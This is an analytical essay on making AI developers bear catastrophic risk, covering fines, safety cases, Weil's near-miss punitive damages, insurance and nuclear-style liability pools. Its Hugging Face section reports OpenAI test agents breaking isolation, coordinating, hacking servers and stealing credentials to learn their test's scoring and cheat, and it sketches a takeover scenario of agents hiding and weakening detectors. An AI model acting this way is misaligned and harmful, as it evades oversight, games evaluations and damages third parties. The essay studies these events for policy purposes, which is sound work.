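AI developers could reply that they have plenty to lose. In a catastrophe, founders would lose their fortunes and reputations, employees their jobs and shares, and investors everything they had put in. Any of them might also be among the victims. These risks may well be why some developers do more safety work than the law or their customers require.

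However, the €50 billion already includes most of the financial losses. If the firm's shares become worthless, its founders, employees and investors together lose that amount, whether the cause is lawsuits or customers leaving. At a 0.1% chance, their expected loss is only €50 million. Investors with shares in many other companies have more to lose, because a €2 trillion catastrophe would also damage those companies. They have good reason to want the test, but they rarely decide when a model launches.

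The €50 billion doesn't include the fear of dying. Suppose the catastrophe had a one-in-ten chance of killing the executive who stood to gain €5.4 million by skipping the test. Skipping it would then raise the executive's chance of dying by one in 10,000, roughly an American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident. People accept risks of that size for far less than €5.4 million.

How much self-interest restrains people also depends on how large they think the danger is. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups. If founders think the added risk is a tenth of its true size, they will give a tenth as much weight to everything they fear losing. Even people who take the danger seriously may keep building. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the risk of an extinction-level event at 10% to 25%. Someone with that view may think it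 better for a careful company to lead the field, but a company that wants to lead has a reason to move quickly.

### Fining the missing precaution

The firm's limited wealth matters so much because the firm owes damages only after the catastrophe. A regulator can instead fine the firm for skipping the test, before anyone is harmed.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. For AI catastrophes, the firm's inability to pay is a strong reason to regulate, and so is the difficulty of tracing some harms to a particular model. But developers usually understand their own models better than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on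 liability.

The costs of running regulation and lawsuits are harder to judge. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, regulation works better when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but lawsuits may be cheaper for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules takes time and money. An AI catastrophe is both very unlikely and too large for the firm to pay for. Regulation is probably still the better choice, since relying on lawsuits saves little if they can't influence the firm.

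The fine needed to deter a firm from skipping the test is the firm's gain divided by the chance of punishment, so it doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would cost €10 trillion instead of €2 trillion, the expected harm would rise to €10 billion, but the firm would still expect to pay €50 million in damages, and the same fine would deter it. The size of the disaster matters only when the regulator decides whether to require the test.

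If audits raised the chance of punishment from 40% to 80%, a €500 million fine would be enough. That is 1% of what the example firm can pay, but 5% of its turnover, which exceeds the AI Act's 3% cap. The table shows how much improved detection would help, and how long the firm would have to stay off the EU market to make up the shortfall, assuming a year's absence costs it €1 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Total loss needed | Share of what the firm can pay | Shortfall above the 3% cap | Time off the EU market |
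|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €1 billion | 2% | €700 million | 8.4 months |
| 60% | €667 million | 1.3% | €367 million | 4.4 months |
| 80% | €500 million | 1% | €200 million | 2.4 months |
| 100% | €400 million | 0.8% | €100 million | 1.2 months |

For this firm, then, the legal cap is the obstacle and its wealth is not.

The firm's limited wealth becomes a problem again if it puts its AI work in a subsidiary that can't pay the fine. To prevent that, the subsidiary needs only €500 million of its own or a parent that is liable for the fine. Smaller developers would need much less. If a start-up gains €4 million by skipping a test and has an 80% chance of being punished, it would need €5 million. A minimum asset rule based on the fine would therefore exclude far fewer firms than one based on the harm.

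Damages still give firms a reason to take some precautions. The example firm would willingly spend up to €50 million to remove a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, because that is what it expects to save. Society should be willing to spend up to €2 billion. Regulators can therefore leave many cheap precautions to the threat of damages and concentrate on those that cost between €50 million and €2 billion for the same reduction in risk. This broadly agrees with Shavell's 1983 model, in which the best policy usually combines regulation with liability. In that model, though, liability adds nothing to regulation if firms have very little to lose compared with the harm.

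### Making omissions visible

In Shavell's model, firms must meet the safety standard before they can operate, so nobody has to catch violators. Most AI developers can release a model without permission, so a regulator has to find out whether they skipped a test.

Audits can detect skipped tests more easily than they can establish that a model is safe, because a test leaves results, computing records and staff who remember it. If auditors checked every release and caught 90% of skipped tests, and the regulator imposed a fine in 90% of those cases, a developer that skipped a test would have an 81% chance of being fined. That would be ambitious for the EU's small AI Office, even with so few leading developers to check.

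Shavell (2012) objects that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because regulators have to check for compliance whether or not anyone has been hurt, while courts examine a firm's conduct only after an accident. Courts can therefore look more closely at each case. For catastrophes, the extra cost of checking seems worthwhile. If an audit cost €5 million and preventing one harmful omission saved society €1.6 billion, as in the example, audits would pay for themselves if they prevented one omission in every 320 releases.

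Licensing makes it even easier to punish a firm for skipping the test. The firm can't release the model until it shows that it ran the test, and a release without a licence is hard to hide. The chance of punishment could then approach 100%, although the €400 million fine needed would still exceed the example firm's cap. A slow licensing office would delay careful developers as much as careless ones. A licence for public release would also come too late for dangers that arise during testing, as when OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

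A regulator could also ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already use them. If the developer has to support each claim with a test, the regulator can see when a test is missing. If the developer invents a result instead, the regulator can punish that as a second violation.

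### Choosing the wrong precautions

Fines for missing precautions work only if the precautions reduce the risk. If the example firm's test could not have detected the flaw that leads to the catastrophe, the fine makes the firm give up €400 million without making the catastrophe less likely. The public may also trust the model too much because it was tested.

A regulator that can't tell firms apart also has to set one rule for all. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it is too strict for safer firms and too lenient for more dangerous ones. Suppose each firm would gain €400 million by skipping the test, which would add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at some firms and only 0.01% at others. Requiring the test saves society €1.6 billion at each dangerous firm and wastes €200 million at each safer one, so the rule is worthwhile if more than one firm in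 nine is dangerous. If the regulator can identify the safer firms, for instance by the capability of their models, it can exempt them and avoid the waste.

Damages don't avoid these mistakes entirely. Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer assume that courts, like regulators, make errors about which precautions are worth taking. Under negligence, a judge has to decide after a disaster what the developer should have done, and may find it hard to judge fairly how likely the disaster seemed beforehand. Strict liability avoids that question, but it leaves the choice of precautions to a firm that ignores 97.5% of the harm.

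Firms may also follow the letter of a rule without serving its purpose. Suppose a proper test costs the example firm €400 million, including the cost of delay, and a quick, useless one costs €40 million. Running the useless test saves the firm €360 million, almost as much as skipping the test entirely. But a bad test is harder to prove than a missing one. If the chance of punishment fell from 80% to 20%, the smallest fine that deters would rise from €500 million to €1.8 billion. Writing a more detailed rule helps only until the firm finds another shortcut. It would be better for an independent tester to run the test or judge its quality, as long as the firm can't choose the most lenient tester.

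AI rules also go out of date quickly. Friedman's example is a law that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The law would not cover equally dangerous models with fewer parameters if developers found ways to build them. He argues that regulators also have less expertise and money than the leading developers, so by the time they understand a system well enough to write a rule, the technology may have changed.

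Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the general duty in the law and letting a regulator update the list of required tests. Alternatively, each developer could write its own safety plan and pay a fine for breaking it. Such plans can change as fast as the models do, but the fines give developers a reason to promise less, so the regulator would still need to set a minimum standard for the plans.

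Even a good, up-to-date rule leaves some risk that nobody pays for. In the earlier example, the model still had a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe after the firm ran the test. The expected harm from releasing it is €4 billion, but the firm expects to pay €100 million under strict liability and nothing under negligence. If the release is worth €1 billion to the firm and its users together, the firm should not release the model, but it will. Shavell points out that safety rules don't correct this, because a firm that follows them doesn't pay for the harm that remains. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence could block the release, but it would have to estimate the remaining risk.

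## Can a near miss be penalised for the catastrophe that did not happen?

The threat of damages for a catastrophe does little to deter the example firm, because it couldn't pay most of them. But a dangerous AI system may well cause smaller accidents first, and the firm could pay for those. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a model causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the circumstances suggest that the harm could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

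### How the damages would work

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

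The punitive part covers only harm for which the damages would be too large to collect. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion, while his paper puts the insurable limit at $1 trillion. He would have courts start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that shows it can insure itself for more.

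Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that nobody could collect.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that the developer could pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
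- EA is the average of that measure across all the harms the developer could pay for.

The last fraction shifts punitive damages towards the accidents that reveal most about the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might cause two kinds of accident, unauthorised hacking and bad medical advice, that are equally likely and equally costly. Precautions against the hacking have an EP of 1 and precautions against the bad advice have an EP of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. A victim of the hacking would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of the bad advice with the same injury. The fraction doesn't change the total that the developer expects to pay.

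N is the risk as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the model, with the information it had or should have had. That information excludes the accident. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators could estimate N by listing the ways in which the model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances were 2% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%, as in the example. Adding up the risks would give a minimum for N, because the evaluators might not think of everything.

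Weil defines CT in his formula as expected harm, but he also says a court can find it by adding up the harm the system has actually done, as he does in his clinical trial example. The two figures are the same only if the accident was certain to happen. If the trial had a 5% chance of going wrong in this way, the developer would expect to pay 5% of the $2 billion, or $100 million, for a risk worth $2 billion. To charge for the whole risk, the court has to divide by the chance of the accident, just as a regulator has to divide a fine by the chance of punishment.

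### What the example firm would pay

Suppose skipping the safety step also adds a 5% chance of a near miss that does €200 million of harm. Ordinary damages for the near miss would cost the firm €10 million on average. Adding the €50 million expected loss from a catastrophe brings its expected damages to €60 million, compared with a gain of €400 million from skipping the step.

To deter the firm, punitive damages would have to cost it another €340 million on average. Since the firm would pay them only one time in 20, the award would have to be €340 million ÷ 0.05, or €6.8 billion, which is 34 times the harm done.

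Making the firm bear the whole risk takes a much larger award. Of the €2 billion of expected harm from the catastrophe, €1.95 billion is uncollectable. Dividing that by 5% gives an award of €39 billion, or 195 times the harm, which the firm could barely pay. If the court instead used Weil's shortcut and divided by the harm actually done, the award would be €1.95 billion. The firm would then expect to pay €157.5 million in total, so it would skip the step.

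The award grows as near misses become less likely, until the firm can't pay it. Call the chance of a near miss q. After paying €200 million in compensation, the firm has €49.8 billion left, so it can bear the whole risk only if:

€1.95 billion ÷ q ≤ €49.8 billion

This requires q to be at least about 3.9%. Deterring the firm from skipping the step is easier. Its expected loss from the threat of losing all €50 billion after a near miss has to be €350 million, which requires only a 0.7% chance of that loss.

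| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages that deter the firm | Punitive damages that cover the whole risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3.3 billion | €19.5 billion |
| 5% | €6.8 billion | €39 billion |
| 1% | €34.8 billion | €195 billion (more than the firm has) |
| 0.5% | €69.8 billion (more than the firm has) | €390 billion (more than the firm has) |

The firm pays only if someone notices the near miss, traces it to the firm, sues and wins, so these chances have to include all of those steps. If victims succeed only half the time, a 5% chance of a near miss becomes a 2.5% chance of an award, and awards can no longer make the firm bear the whole risk. The award needed to deter the firm roughly doubles, to €13.8 billion.

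### Would American courts allow it?

Under current American law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In the interview, Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, meaning conduct so careless that even most careless people would avoid it. A developer that followed normal industry practice would rarely count as reckless, however dangerous the practice was. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil adds that courts could drop the requirement for AI only by changing the rule for other harms too.

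Weil thinks requiring especially bad conduct makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to make up for ordinary damages that deter too little. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago about injurers who avoid being sued, and courts didn't adopt it. Many judges and scholars think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and on that view it is odd to punish a developer that did nothing especially bad.

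The US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair treatment by the law. At nine to one, the example firm would pay €1.8 billion in punitive damages after a near miss. Its total expected damages would be €150 million, so it would skip the step. Under a nine-to-one limit, this firm would take the step only if the chance of a near miss were at least 17.5%.

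Weil points out that some precedents support multiples above this limit, and the Supreme Court has sometimes considered the harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. If courts compared the award with the potential harm, a €39 billion award would be small relative to €2 trillion of potential harm.

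That comparison would probably fail under a later case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). The Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would harm is outside the lawsuit. This seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because it concerns the purpose of the award.

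Weil thinks legislation could help. State legislatures can abolish the recklessness requirement, and a statute specifying in advance what developers might owe would address one of the Court's concerns, that defendants should have fair notice of the penalty. It is less clear that notice would overcome the rule about people outside the lawsuit. Most continental European legal systems don't award punitive damages, so a European version would have to take another form.

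### Can a jury estimate a tiny risk?

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, after hearing experts who disagree about whether there is any risk at all. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that deterrence depends on the award developers expect. If juries' estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the errors cancel out.

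A jury's overestimates and underestimates of the risk don't quite cancel out when the award is close to everything the firm has. Suppose a jury is equally likely to put the added chance of catastrophe at 0.02% or 0.18%, which average to the true 0.1%. The first estimate leads to punitive damages of €7.8 billion and the second to €70.2 billion. The firm can pay only €49.8 billion of the second, so it expects to pay €28.8 billion on average instead of €39 billion. That is still four times the amount needed to deter it from skipping the step. A jury could underestimate the risk by about four-fifths and still deter the firm, but not by nine-tenths.

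Juries may also tend to overestimate the risk of a worse accident, because it is easier to imagine when they have just heard how this one happened. A jury that raised its estimate for that reason would be counting the accident as evidence, against Weil's instructions. It is hard to see how a judge could detect this.

Weil's other reply is that regulators face the same problem with less information, because they have to act before anything has gone wrong. That is true when they decide how strict a rule should be. But to justify fining the example firm for skipping the test, a regulator needs to know only that the added risk is above 0.02%. Weil's method requires a specific estimate of the risk, because the award is proportional to it.

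The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a version that left less room for judgment. Courts would have a list of ways AI might get out of control, and a fixed formula would increase punitive damages with the number of items that applied to the accident. Weil objects that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions, and that weighting them equally is arbitrary. He would accept a better formula in a statute, if anyone could devise one.

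Cristian Trout wants the government to charge developers a fee for the risk in advance. He argues that, compared with the alternatives, a fee would make better use of what developers know about their own systems and make it clearer to them which risks to reduce. The second point seems right, because a developer facing an unlikely €39 billion award has a strong reason to act but may not learn what a jury considers dangerous until the trial. But a fee would depend on estimates of the same tiny probabilities.

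An award worth hundreds of times the injury would also attract exaggerated claims, and perhaps people who provoked the accident. Weil has suggested paying part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would reduce that temptation but give both sides a reason to settle. If half of the €39 billion went to a fund, the victims would get €19.7 billion at trial, including compensation, and the firm would pay €39.2 billion. Both would do better by settling for €25 billion, but the fund would then get nothing unless the law also gave it a share of settlements.

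### Suppressing the warning signs

The formula penalises firms for near misses, so Weil worries that a firm might prevent those without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it might train a model not to commit the petty frauds that lead to lawsuits, without changing what the model would do if it had the chance to cause much more harm.

His formula partly guards against firms making near misses less likely without reducing the catastrophic risk. If a firm halves the chance of a near miss in this way, CT halves while N stays the same, so the punitive damages for each remaining near miss double. Its expected punitive damages stay the same, so it gains almost nothing.

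But this works only while the firm can pay the larger award. Suppose the example firm cuts the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. The award should rise from €39 billion to €195 billion, but the firm can lose at most €50 billion. Its expected payments after near misses fall from €1.96 billion to €500 million, a saving of almost €1.5 billion for preventing an average of €8 million of harm. If it cuts the chance of a near miss to 0.5%, it can also go back to skipping the safety step.

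The 3.9% threshold is therefore also the point below which a firm profits from suppressing near misses. Above it, deterring suppression depends on the court knowing how likely a near miss was. If the court didn't notice that near misses had become less likely and kept the award at €39 billion, the firm would gain from any suppression, even above the threshold.

Weil answered readers who raised this by saying that the formula should put heavy weight on EP, which measures whether precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. That helps when the firm faces several kinds of near miss, because the law can then reward it most for preventing the kinds where precautions also reduce the large harm. When there is only one kind, EP and EA are equal, so the weight makes no difference.

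Some catastrophes may come without any near miss, because a model that could cause one might also be good at hiding its faults until it does. Weil accepts that his method fails for risks like these. The method doesn't require many near misses, since the expectation of paying influences developers, but they have to think a near miss is reasonably likely to come before a catastrophe. If they expect a model either to work well or to fail completely, punitive damages give them no reason to be careful.

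The firm may also hide a near miss. Suppose the award is €6.8 billion and a concealed incident has a 30% chance of coming to light. Reporting it costs €6.8 billion, and hiding it costs about €2 billion on average. To make reporting cheaper, the award for a concealed incident would have to exceed €22.7 billion. If the award for a reported incident were the full €39 billion, the award for a concealed one would have to exceed €130 billion, which the firm doesn't have. A court could instead give a large discount for prompt reporting, but that would also weaken deterrence.

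METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has proposed that companies systematically log cases where AI agents act against their developers' intentions, and that the worst cases be investigated more deeply (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A log would make concealment harder, because leaving out an incident would itself be a violation. But if a plaintiff could use the log to claim billions, staff would be careful about what they wrote in it. Air safety investigators face a similar difficulty, and many countries restrict the use of their findings in court.

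### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real case to the near misses that Weil had in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". The AI agents responsible were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat.

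The harm was well within what OpenAI could pay. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other company's service. Compensation would probably cover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and perhaps some lost business. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. This was a public request, not a claim for damages, so it is at best a rough guide to the harm.

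It is much harder to say what worse outcome was plausible. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She describes a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company, recruits newer models and weakens the systems meant to detect it, until it controls the company. She thinks that, compared with earlier cases of cheating, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to such a takeover. But she expected agents to be capable of the first stage in about six months, which suggests that the agents in July probably were not.

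OpenAI could make that point in court. It could add that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, that the model mainly responsible was never meant for release, and that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Weil accepts the general argument that a developer might not have risked anything much worse if it can show it had good reason to be confident that its system had only narrow goals. A plaintiff might do better by pointing to a less dramatic outcome, such as agents with the same access damaging models and datasets that thousands of other companies rely on. That damage could be very expensive, but OpenAI might be able to pay for it, in which case Weil's formula wouldn't count it.

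The court would have to estimate these risks as they stood on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By then the company had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so it shut the system down and blocked the routes they had used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response didn't know how extensively the agents had been communicating, and that some early signals look clearer in hindsight.

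These warnings would help a plaintiff prove negligence, and perhaps recklessness if a jury thought the company had understood them. But they would also reduce the punitive damages. Suppose a jury decided that the tests carried a one-in-10,000 chance of an uncollectable $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $100 million. If an intrusion like this one had a 5% chance, the award would be $2 billion. If the warnings showed that the chance was 50%, the award would be $200 million. The arithmetic is sound, because a developer that expects near misses also expects to pay more often, but a jury might find it strange that ignoring more warnings leads to a smaller award.

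The court would also have to decide how far precautions against this intrusion would have reduced the larger risk. Blocking one route evidently did little, since the agents found another by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Cutting the test computers off from the internet, or stopping the run when the agents misbehaved, would probably have reduced both risks. So the value of EP depends on which precaution the court thinks OpenAI should have taken, which the formula doesn't determine.

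None of this is likely to reach a court, because Delangue has said he has no plans to sue. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Weil says OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an AI agent's break-in very differently. A plaintiff would most likely have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, which means showing that the harm was foreseeable. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that foreseeability will become easier to show if such incidents become more common. California's AB 316 prevents a developer from escaping liability by blaming the AI, according to *When AI Goes Rogue*, but it leaves other defences available.

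The case also shows how easily a developer might conceal a near miss. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then invited METR in and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage other developers from bringing in outside researchers, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. If those transcripts could have supported a claim for billions, OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to advise against sharing them.

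### Fines in place of punitive damages

No statute, bill or lawsuit seems to use Weil's formula. He was still presenting it as a proposal in February 2026 and regularly consults with legislators, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026).

A regulator could do something similar by imposing a larger fine when a violation leads to a near miss. Unlike a lawsuit, this doesn't require a victim who is willing to sue, and the American limits on punitive damages don't apply to fines, although the Constitution separately forbids excessive ones. English courts already base fines for health and safety offences partly on how serious and how likely the potential harm was, even if nobody was hurt.

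Under the AI Act, the Commission could treat a near miss as evidence that a violation was serious, but the 3% cap would still apply. If it would already fine the example firm €300 million for skipping the step, it could not increase the fine after a near miss. Even without the cap, it would be easier to deter the firm by fining it for the missing precaution. That fine would need to be €1 billion, while a fine imposed only after a near miss that happens 5% of the time would need to be €6.8 billion.

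Fines and punitive damages can work together where the cap on fines stays in place. The €300 million fine costs the firm €120 million on average and ordinary damages cost it €60 million, which leaves €220 million of its gain. Punitive damages of €4.4 billion after a near miss would offset the rest. They would still be 22 times the harm, well above what American courts usually accept.

Near-miss penalties are most useful for risks that no rule covers, such as the 0.2% chance of catastrophe that remained after the example firm ran the test. The firm expected to pay only €100 million of the €4 billion in expected harm, so it released the model to gain €1 billion. If the release also had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, strict liability with punitive damages of €39 billion would make the firm bear the remaining €3.9 billion of expected harm, and it would not release the model. Under current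 law it would still release the model, because it had been neither reckless nor negligent and so would not owe those damages.

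## Can insurance, pooled liability or the state cover the rest?

If skipping the safety step led to the €2 trillion catastrophe, the example firm could pay €50 billion and its victims would bear the other €1.95 trillion. An insurer, the firm's rivals or the state could pay some of the remainder. Any of these payments would help the victims, but the firm may not have to contribute to them, and it becomes more careful only if skipping the step costs it more.

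### Compulsory insurance

A firm has little reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay, so lawmakers would have to make insurance compulsory. If they required the example firm to buy €20 billion of cover on top of what it can already pay, victims of the catastrophe could collect €70 billion, or 3.5% of their losses instead of 2.5%. Insurance would do more for victims of smaller disasters. If a start-up with €100 million caused €2 billion of harm, insurance could raise victims' compensation from 5% to 100% of their losses.

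Insurance deters mainly through its price. An insurer that knew the example firm had skipped the step would add €20 million to the premium to cover the extra 0.1% chance of paying out €20 billion. The firm also expects to lose €50 million of its own, so skipping the step would cost it €70 million, less than the €400 million it would gain.

Insurers can also inspect a firm, exclude some harms from the policy, or refuse cover unless the firm takes certain precautions. If the law requires insurance, refusing cover keeps the model off the market, much as refusing a licence would. But the insurer, like the firm, ignores most of the harm because it can lose only €20 billion in a €2 trillion catastrophe. A €400 million test therefore saves it just €20 million on average, and it would do better to sell cover at a slightly higher price without requiring the test.

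Insurance can make firms less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If an insurer would pay for all the harm from a €10 billion accident, a firm whose premium didn't depend on its conduct would have no financial reason to prevent one.

### When do insurers reduce harm?

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares cases from other industries to find out when insurers make their customers safer. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he says the company didn't fund the research, and he describes failures as well as successes.

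Insurers seem to do the most to make firms safer when they cover a few large customers against rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants in the United States, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium to reflect what it finds. Studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks also suggest that insurance made firms safer. For frequent, minor pollution, it had little effect or made matters worse. Inspections are worth paying for when a single policy could cost the insurer a very large sum, but not when the insurer has thousands of small policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.

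An insurer can also save money by helping a customer avoid liability rather than prevent harm. Trout cites research finding that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information, and that insurers of employers often focus on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. He thinks strict liability reduces this problem because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under negligence, an insurer that covered a whole industry might oppose better safety practices. Courts often judge firms by what their industry normally does, so if one customer improved its practices, the others could look negligent.

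Insurers also have to think of a risk before they can price it. Life insurers plan for epidemics and coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic, but business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the US government agreed to share the losses. Even with rough estimates, AI insurers could probably manage a disaster they had considered, such as an attack on a power grid, but one they had never considered might ruin them.

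### What AI insurance covers now

According to Trout, insurance brokers in late 2025 expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false statements by chatbots. Few of those policies mentioned AI, but insurers were starting to exclude it as losses grew. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. Several start-ups and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re were selling policies written for AI, but only for small and medium-sized accidents.

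Catastrophes were almost entirely uninsured. Policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for any one error. Even in other industries, the largest policies cover only a few billion dollars, and Trout estimates that one company could assemble at most $20 billion in coverage.

Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover an AI developer for several hundred million dollars, at a premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Premiums for cyber insurance are typically 0.05% to 0.5%. He thinks nobody would offer AI catastrophe cover much above $500 million without government pressure.

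If €2 billion of cover were available at 6% to 10% a year, it would cost the example firm €120 million to €200 million a year. With the safety step, the firm has a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe, so the insurer would expect to pay out only €4 million. Most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty and the capital it has to hold. Skipping the step raises the chance of catastrophe by half, to 0.3%. If the insurer raised the premium in proportion, the firm would pay an extra €60 million to €100 million a year. It would have to pay the increase for at least four years before the total exceeded the €400 million gain.

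The insurer would also have to know that the firm had skipped the step. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. If they are right, premiums will depend on things that are easy to check, such as a developer's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums might discourage a firm from expanding too fast, but not from skipping a test. Trout replies that insurers can still insist on specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login.

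Trout would require only the leading developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against a list of catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. He would also ban "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a large developer could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself. Since ordinary insurers would refuse to sell such policies, he wants the developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government would force insurers to provide the cover together, at a higher price.

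Trout concluded that racing and overconfidence were probably bigger problems for the largest developers than their limited assets. He tested this against a $20 billion liability because that was the most insurers could cover. In a €2 trillion catastrophe, a firm's limited assets would matter a great deal, but insurance would do very little to make up for them.

### How American nuclear operators share the bill

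The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance with a pool. If a reactor has an accident, its operator is responsible for the public's claims even if a supplier was at fault. The money comes in three layers:

1. The operator must carry private insurance, which since January 2024 has been $500 million for each site with a large reactor.
2. If that runs out, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% can bring the total for both layers to a little over $16 billion.
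3. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised only to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

The second layer dates from 1975 and gradually replaced an earlier government guarantee. Operators paid for that guarantee through a fee based on reactor size, which gave them no reason to run a reactor more safely once they had built it.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million, so the second layer has never paid out. A worse accident could exhaust it. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, about four times what the American scheme could raise. The Japanese government financed those payments, and the country's other nuclear operators have had to contribute.

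From 1975, each operator could owe money after another's accident, so all of them had a financial reason to watch each other. Trout points out that they did little about it until Three Mile Island, four years later. They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators, and a mutual insurer that now uses those inspections to set premiums. Four years is a short trial, but it suggests that a small chance of a future bill did little to change operators' behavior. At today's amounts, an operator with one reactor would pay about 1% of the total.

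The institute has since become one of the more successful examples of an industry policing itself. It relies mostly on peer pressure and turns to the regulator when that fails. In one case, it forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information about the company to the regulator, which could have revoked the owner's licence.

### Would AI companies police each other?

Friedman proposes a similar pool for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the guaranty funds of American states, which charge surviving insurers when another insurer goes bankrupt and can't pay its customers.

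Suppose five companies like the example firm had to join the pool. Together they could pay €250 billion, so victims of the catastrophe would collect 12.5% of their losses, five times what one firm could pay. This may be optimistic, because an AI disaster would probably scare investors away from the whole industry. If the four other firms lost half their value, the pool would shrink to €150 billion. Letting them pay in instalments, as nuclear operators can, would help if they survived.

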